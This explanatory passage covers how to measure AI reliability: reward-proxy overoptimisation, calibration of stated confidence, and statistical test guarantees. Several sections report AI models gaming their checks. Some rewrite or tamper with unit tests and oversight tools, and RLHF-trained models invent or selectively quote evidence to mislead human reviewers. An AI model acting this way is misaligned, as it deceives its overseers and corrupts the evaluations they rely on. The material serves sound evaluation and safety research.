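Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still made accurate predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Optimising a larger language model didn't make the gold score peak earlier. A penalty on divergence, which developers often add to reinforcement learning, only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence,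 although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also calculated, but didn't test, how collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy along the way might change the gold score. If α and β stay the same in each round, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score.

Gao and colleagues prove the shrinkage formula for a normally distributed goal with independent error that is either normal or very small. If that were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or something else was going on. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

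KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same effect. The curves also leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want, since they measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. At n = 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer to the riddle was a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge.

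### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model there is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Any given question makes a fraction p of them relevant. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers. For a model whose KL divergence from a starting model that ignores the rewards is at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

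σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the divergence. The reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed under the starting model, so a standard inequality limits how far a change of K nats can raise its average. For any positive *u*, the gain is at most K/*u* + *u*σ²/2, and minimising over *u* gives σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so choosing any other answer gains nothing on average. At best, a method finds the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

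Take σ = 1 and pM = 1,000. Since log 2,001 is about 7.6, the bound rises with the divergence until K = 7.6 and then stays at √15.2, or about 3.9. A divergence of 7.6 corresponds to choosing the best of about 5,400 answers. Doubling the data raises the ceiling only to 4.07, and raising it to 7.8, twice its original value, would require a pM of about eight trillion.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. For suitably chosen comparisons, some proxy achieves a gain of the same order as the bound, even when the labels are noisy. But the bound is only an upper limit on the gain and doesn't imply that the gold score will decline. A real proxy can gain much less than the bound allows, and the gold score can fall while the bound stays flat.

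They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest average gold score. According to the theory, this peak should grow with √(log M). That curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. It fitted far better than curves proportional to M or √M.

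The evidence for the exact shape is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root when labels were error-free (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better when they were noisy. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better, more clearly with error-free labels. Either way, returns on extra data diminish steeply, which matters most to a developer. The gold scores weren't normally distributed in the four questions that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the fit doesn't seem to depend entirely on the assumption of normality. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

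### Whether a sparse proxy leads to disaster

A proxy built from too little data is merely unhelpful in Aouad and colleagues' model, but in the theorem from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* it is disastrous once the agent is capable enough. The results differ because Aouad and colleagues assume that an answer not covered by the data is as good as the average one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that nearly all the unfamiliar outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are close to worthless, while an agent that acts at random is too incompetent to do much damage.

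By the theorem, a safe proxy needs at least D/q bits. D is the KL divergence between a coin toss that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v, where V is the lowest acceptable value and v is roughly the value of pursuing a random objective. q is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits if q is one in a billion, and at least 8 if q is a half. The v intended in the paper is much smaller, but D grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, so the bound depends heavily on q.

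If an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens, q is certainly tiny. But the basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, and people don't judge the world that way. The paper therefore adds a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and q becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. It argues that q stays tiny, but this assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are reachable or none are. That is hard to accept, because a group such as "the power grid ran all year without an outage" covers an immense number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could surely bring about one of them.

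Other assumptions are open to doubt. The theorem treats what people want as independent of what is achievable, although people's wishes probably depend partly on the world they live in. It also assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective. The paper notes that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and that the theorem does not cover continual feedback from people. The result is a good reason not to give a fixed proxy to an unlimited optimiser, but it gives little idea of how close any present system is to the danger.

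### Programs that pass the tests without doing the task

Unit tests are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Programmers use them to check code, and developers of AI models also reward models in training for passing them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that such checks are narrow, although many people expect them to be hard to game because they are objective. A model can write code that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs. If it has access to the tests, it can also rewrite them, which the survey puts in the same category as tampering with logs and other oversight tools.

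*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions recent reports of AI agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. It cites *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026), which measures how readily language models exploit test cases.

Rewriting a test has much the same effect as the bug that added 20 points, because it earns full marks however bad the code is. It also distorts results most on hard tasks. If one attempt in a thousand games the tests, about 0.2% of passes are fake on a task that honest attempts solve half the time, but about ten in eleven are fake on a task that they solve once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who lets a model keep trying until something passes will therefore get the least trustworthy results on the hardest problems.

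### Plotting the proxy against a costlier measure

The most direct way to estimate the inflation is to score a fresh sample of cases with a second, more laborious measure that nobody has optimised for, and to plot both scores against the amount of optimisation. For code, the second measure could be new tests that the model can't see or edit, or a careful review by an experienced programmer. For a medical model, it could be a follow-up examination of the patients.

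The plot needs several levels of optimisation pressure, including none. These could be n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for best-of-n, saved versions of the model for training, or successive revisions for prompts. Using the same fresh cases at every level helps because differences between the cases then largely cancel out. If the costlier scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 400 cases has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a drop of 0.2 but not one of 0.02. For a single method, the horizontal axis can show KL divergence or log n. The proxy score is a better axis for comparing methods, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on it in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

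If both curves rise but the gap between them widens, the optimisation is still helping, and the developer should quote the costlier score. If the costlier score has levelled off, further optimisation is wasted. If it has fallen, the developer should return to the version where it peaked. A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

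Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately, because the gap between them depends on the units of the proxy. One of Wahi's cases shows why both are needed. Automatically revising a prompt raised a judging model's acceptance rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept, but the system's precision in identifying defects hadn't changed.

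The plot covers only the pressure already applied. Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, while Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores well beyond their original data. Those predictions concerned one kind of task and models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down for more capable models. A developer who increases the pressure should therefore take new measurements rather than extrapolate from the fitted curve.

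The more expensive measure is also a proxy. Human reviewers, for example, may overrate a model whose training has made its answers more convincing. Choosing the peak of the plot also favours levels that scored well by chance. If five levels are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.06 too high on average. The developer should take the final reported score from another fresh sample, since repeated use of the same one would gradually inflate the more expensive measure too.

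## Testing what a stated confidence is worth

A test score describes a system's answers as a group, but people usually have to act on one answer at a time. Many systems indicate how confident they are in an answer, either with a percentage or just with wording that sounds sure. How much this helps depends on how often answers given with that much confidence are right, which anyone can check using questions whose answers they already know.

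### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes text by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. If a question has options A to D, the probability the model computes for "B" is its *internal probability* for that answer. Its *stated confidence* is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Its *tone* is how confident the prose sounds, which affects readers even when nobody asks.

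A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its internal probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the right date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the internal probability was spread over many days. Somebody who asked only once would have seen a precise date and no sign of doubt. Many commercial systems don't show internal probabilities, so users have only the stated number and the tone.

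### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, six of them right. System A states 90% confidence for five answers and 60% for the other five, while system B states 60% for all ten.

| Answer | Outcome | A's confidence | A's squared error | B's confidence | B's squared error |
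|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
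| Average | | | 0.225 | | 0.240 |

The averages in the last row are the *Brier scores*, and lower is better. Each squared error is (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system gets its best expected Brier score by stating its real chance of being right.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. System A was right on 80% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence and 40% of those it gave with 60% confidence. The two groups are the same size, so its ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15. System B gave every answer with 60% confidence and was right on 60% of them, so its ECE is zero.

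B is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Any system can reach a zero ECE by always stating its overall accuracy, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The AUC, which researchers used to judge the sepsis models, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With ties counting as half, it is 0.71 for A and 0.5, or chance level, for B.

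A's fault is also easier to correct. Anyone with the table can read A's 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, which lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. Relabelling B's number would not make it informative. A buyer should therefore ask for the AUC or the Brier score as well as the ECE.

Ten answers are far too few for a real test. With five answers given at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system's measured accuracy would differ from 90% by about 12 percentage points on average. With 100 such answers, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

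### How well models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. There were 50 questions each on physical situations, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

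The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. The researchers compare them with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time (¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25²). Five models scored worse than this baseline.

The blind guesser scores well partly because its answers are predictably wrong. A fairer comparison for a model that is right with frequency *a* is the score it would get by always stating a confidence of *a*, which is *a*(1 − *a*). The table makes this comparison for the two best models and the five that missed the researchers' baseline.

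| Model | Answers right | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

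By this standard, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. Nearly all its stated confidences were either about 25% or above 80%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

The test is small and uses only English multiple-choice questions, so it gives little information about long answers or conversations. Outsiders can't inspect the questions. On the supposedly unknowable ones, some models stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that some wrong options were easy to rule out. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person is a weak baseline. Newer generations have also overtaken the models tested.

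### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests penalize a model for admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who select models for high scores on such tests therefore favor models that guess.

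Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which by its own formula belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One with a 60% chance loses 0.6 points, and one with a 75% chance breaks even.

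Systems A and B from the table would each get 6 points under right-or-wrong grading. With a threshold of 0.75, A would answer only the five questions where it states 90% confidence, and would score 4 − 3 = 1. B would never reach the threshold, so it would answer nothing and score 0. Either system would score −6 if it answered every question.

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to *pretraining* as well as to grading. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. They don't think this makes errors inevitable in a finished system, since a program could answer a fixed list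 of questions and abstain on all others.

The grading argument explains why a model would answer when it could abstain, but not why it would also state an inflated confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, it could guess a date and add that it is 5% sure without losing any points. Kalai and colleagues concede that their framework treats all errors as equally serious and fits single factual questions better than long texts, which can contain many claims. They did not train models under both kinds of grading to measure how much of the guessing goes away. Grading alone also can't easily explain why models guess at very different rates when their developers face many of the same benchmarks.

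### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and includes a measure of guessing, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. OpenAI had recently cut its rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so the 59% may not be strictly comparable with the 51%.

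A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model with a high rate can also know a lot. When the test came out in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the most right answers, 53%, and a guessing rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

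The firm therefore also reports a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. Together with its guessing rate, this implies that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and had a net score of 46, so about 22% were wrong. Right-or-wrong grading would put Fable ahead by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, Carbon would get about 45 and Fable about 2, although both might have abstained more often under that rule.

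Developers' own figures may measure something else. In September 2026, Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had first given GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and then changed it to 2%, compared with Artificial Analysis' 51%. Different definitions can give very different rates even on the same questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and leaves 20 unanswered has a hallucination rate of 50% by Artificial Analysis' definition, but it is wrong on only 20% of all questions and 25% of those it answers.

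### How post-training damages calibration

A model's internal probabilities are often well calibrated right after pretraining. Pretraining scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, which, like the Brier score, rewards accurate probabilities. *Post-training*, which uses example replies and rewards for good replies to turn the model into an assistant, usually doesn't reward calibration.

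Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right, option B has a 40% chance, and training rewards only right answers. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always picks A gets 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of writing "A" towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used multiple-choice questions from many subjects to compare six open-weight models with their versions from before post-training. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the internal probabilities by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format, with marked turns for user and assistant, raised the ECE by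 another 2.7 points.

The confidence a model states can depend on who appears to have proposed the answer. In one experiment, models rated their confidence in the same answer when it was presented as their own reply and when it was presented as the user's suggestion. Their confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be their own, by 18 points when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose from a scale of words such as "low" and "very high". Users can reduce this bias by pasting an answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, this lowered the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by an average of 18 points for percentages. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so the effect may be different in the largest commercial models.

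### Internal signals and training that repairs the numbers

An overconfident model may still contain information about its likely errors. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and measured the share of answers that were right. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict this share from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. When questions were grouped by their actual share of right answers, the probe's output for one model had a correlation of 0.80 with that share.

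A second probe could predict the confidence the model would state. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). When a model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the patterns for accuracy and confidence even pointed in opposing directions. Asking for the rating in a separate request may therefore help.

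Miao and Ungar next adjusted the model's internal activity so that the stated number matched the first probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 points in one model, from 14.9 to 3.7 in another and from 36.0 to 10.7 in the third. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. The evidence for this is weaker than the improvement suggests, because the researchers fitted the probe to known results. The probe reads the model's activity before there is an answer, so it may mostly be detecting hard questions, and it can't detect a slip made later in the working. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access could report the probe's number instead.

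Developers can also retrain the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply by *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this helps less than it should because models start out stating a few high values almost all the time. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces, so confidence values it almost never states have almost no effect on the training.

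Their remedy is to teach the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They collect 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of replies for each target value. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on mathematics.

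| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other reasoning | AUC, mathematics | AUC, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 points | 46.9 points | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| First stage only | 14.2 | 25.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.5 | 31.2 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Both | 8.6 | 18.2 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The combination worked best on every measure without reducing accuracy, but its ECE was still twice as high on other kinds of reasoning as on mathematics. A calibration result therefore applies only within a particular regime, and a distribution shift can invalidate it. The first stage alone nearly halved the ECE on other reasoning but made the model worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so the problem with system B also occurs in practice.

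A team can check a model's stated confidence against a few hundred of its own cases, using the same prompt and format as in daily work. It should check again whenever the developer changes the model, because post-training can alter calibration even when accuracy improves. With further statistical analysis, the same sample can also yield a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

### How readers respond to confident answers

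Developers often post-train models on what people approve of, and people can approve of an answer because it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two 7-billion-parameter models, which are old and small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both against automatic stand-ins for human approval, then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs.

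After the training, reviewers approved the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the stand-in, and the programs 14 points more often, though correctness hardly changed. The reviewers also became worse at catching errors. In one version of the question task, they approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after. They were also highly confident more often when they marked a wrong answer as right.

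Part of the reason was that the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests reviewers usually try. An assured tone may also have contributed. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, but their own experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of the other changes. The reviewers also had only three minutes for a question about a passage of several thousand words and ten minutes for a program, so the effect might be smaller for people with more time.

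The errors were also hard to detect from the model's internals. One probe had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on these errors. A probe like Miao and Ungar's therefore needs to be tested separately on the kind of error that matters.

An organisation that relies on people to check a system's answers can measure how easily those reviewers are misled. It can mix known wrong answers, written by the same system in its usual style, into their normal work and count how many they approve. If they approve 40%, the review removes only 60% of such errors, even if the reviewers feel they are being careful.

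## Getting a statistical guarantee from test data

A labelled sample of the cases a system handles can show whether its stated confidence is calibrated. It can also support a guarantee that the system's error rate is below some limit, even if nobody can inspect its inner workings. Such a guarantee comes with a confidence level. At 95%, a system whose true error rate is above the limit would pass the tests at most 5% of the time.

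### A run of tests without failures

Suppose a system fails independently on a share *p* of cases. It then gets through *n* tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand, a tester needs enough tests that a system failing once per thousand cases would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

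Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 independent tests with no failures. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of tests needed is close to 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%, so a limit of one in a billion at 99% takes about 4.6 billion tests. A plan that tolerates one failure raises the 2,995 tests to about 4,740, and the tester has to choose the plan before starting. If the tester repairs a fault, the count has to start again because the repaired system is a different system.

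Many published guarantees rely on *Hoeffding's inequality*, which applies to the average of any independent results between 0 and 1. After *n* tests, the true failure rate exceeds the measured rate by *t* or more with probability at most e^(−2*nt*²). If there were no failures, the measured rate is zero and *t* must equal *p*, so 95% confidence requires *n* = ln 20/(2*p*²) tests. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is about 1.5 million tests, 500 times as many as the direct calculation requires. For one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or 500 million times as many. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it allows for as much chance variation as a failure rate of 50% would produce, and rare failures vary far less.

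In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to set an acceptable failure rate and developers to prove statistically that their systems meet it. Their example is an automatic braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours, and they suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 99% confidence. At a million test images a second, testing 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images would take about 73,000 years, and testing 4.6 billion would take 77 minutes.

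Their method also estimates how often small disturbances make the system misread each image, by fitting a normal curve to the system's scores. This reduces the number of tests needed only if the curve is accurate far out in the tail, where there are no data to check it. In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated a rate of 94.44% when the true rate was 94.61%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a rate of one in a billion.

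### What 270 million driverless miles can settle

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treats each mile of driving as a test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
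|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the fleet has none at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy hardly affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, since such a fleet would have about 99 deaths. It matters for a much safer fleet, where an exact calculation works better. By that calculation, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a fleet with two deaths needs about 580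 million.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. Allowing for chance in Waymo's own counts, the true reductions are probably 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones.

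Those ranges don't account for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the benchmark upward, assuming that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of the miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. These results show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets.

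Waymo's analysis doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Its 271 million miles fall just short of the 275 million that would be enough with no deaths, and there has been at least one. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025, fell, and died after another car struck them. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, so this crash belongs in it. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. The comparison with 275 million is also rough, because RAND's death rate covers all American roads, while Waymo's analysis covers only city streets in places that get hardly any snow. The analysis leaves out freeways, where the company suspended driverless rides in November 2026.

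The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars. Waymo replies that splitting the record would weaken the statistics and that it assesses each release separately before using it. But for injury crashes, a separate record for each release looks feasible. Human drivers would have about 38 in 10 million miles and Waymo's cars about 7, and the fleet drives millions of miles a week. For serious crashes, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one just to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

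*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects to RAND's approach for a different reason. It argues that developers have reasons for confidence before a car's first mile, so the useful question is how much the driving adds. Suppose a car's death rate is either the same as for human drivers or a tenth of that. After 275 million miles without a death, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 15 to 1. That would raise someone's confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 99%, but from 10% to only 62%, so a clean record can't replace the engineering evidence gathered before the driving.

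### Using the same test set many times

These calculations assume that the tester examines one system. If *k* systems take the same test and the developer reports the best, the chance that at least one of them scores too high by a given margin is up to *k* times as large. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% margin of

√(ln(*k*/0.05) / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 points for the best of 1,000. The increase is modest because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models compared.

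The formula applies only if developers fix all 1,000 models before seeing any scores, but they usually look at one model's score before building the next. Even if they learn only whether each model beat the previous best, a thousand such answers can lead to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different models. For that many models, the formula gives a margin of 19 points, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

In practice, reusing test data seems to have done much less harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. If developers had merely been fitting the old test, the later models should have lost much of their lead. More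 likely, the new images were slightly harder. A 2019 study of more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle website also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Leaked test questions are a more serious problem for language models, whose training text can include published tests. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the originals. The strongest models showed little sign of a drop. A larger sample can't correct for leakage, because questions a model has memorised are not exchangeable with new ones.

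### Sets that contain the right answer

A limit on the overall error rate gives a user no help with a particular answer. *Conformal prediction* instead produces a set of possible answers for each case, with a guarantee on how often the sets contain the right one. The usual version is *split* conformal prediction, which sets a threshold using calibration cases that played no part in training. With multiple-choice questions, 99 calibration cases and an allowed error rate of 10%, it has three steps:

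1. For each calibration question, subtract the model's internal probability for the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little chance.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means every option with an internal probability of at least 15%.

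If the model gives four options 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 97%, the set contains only that one.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed error rate. To see why, add the score of the new question's right answer to the 99 others. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes that score equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set misses the right answer only when the score takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10%. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model tends to produce larger sets, which may be too large to be useful.

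The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new questions. With any one sample of 99 cases, the true coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, it typically differs by about 1 point.

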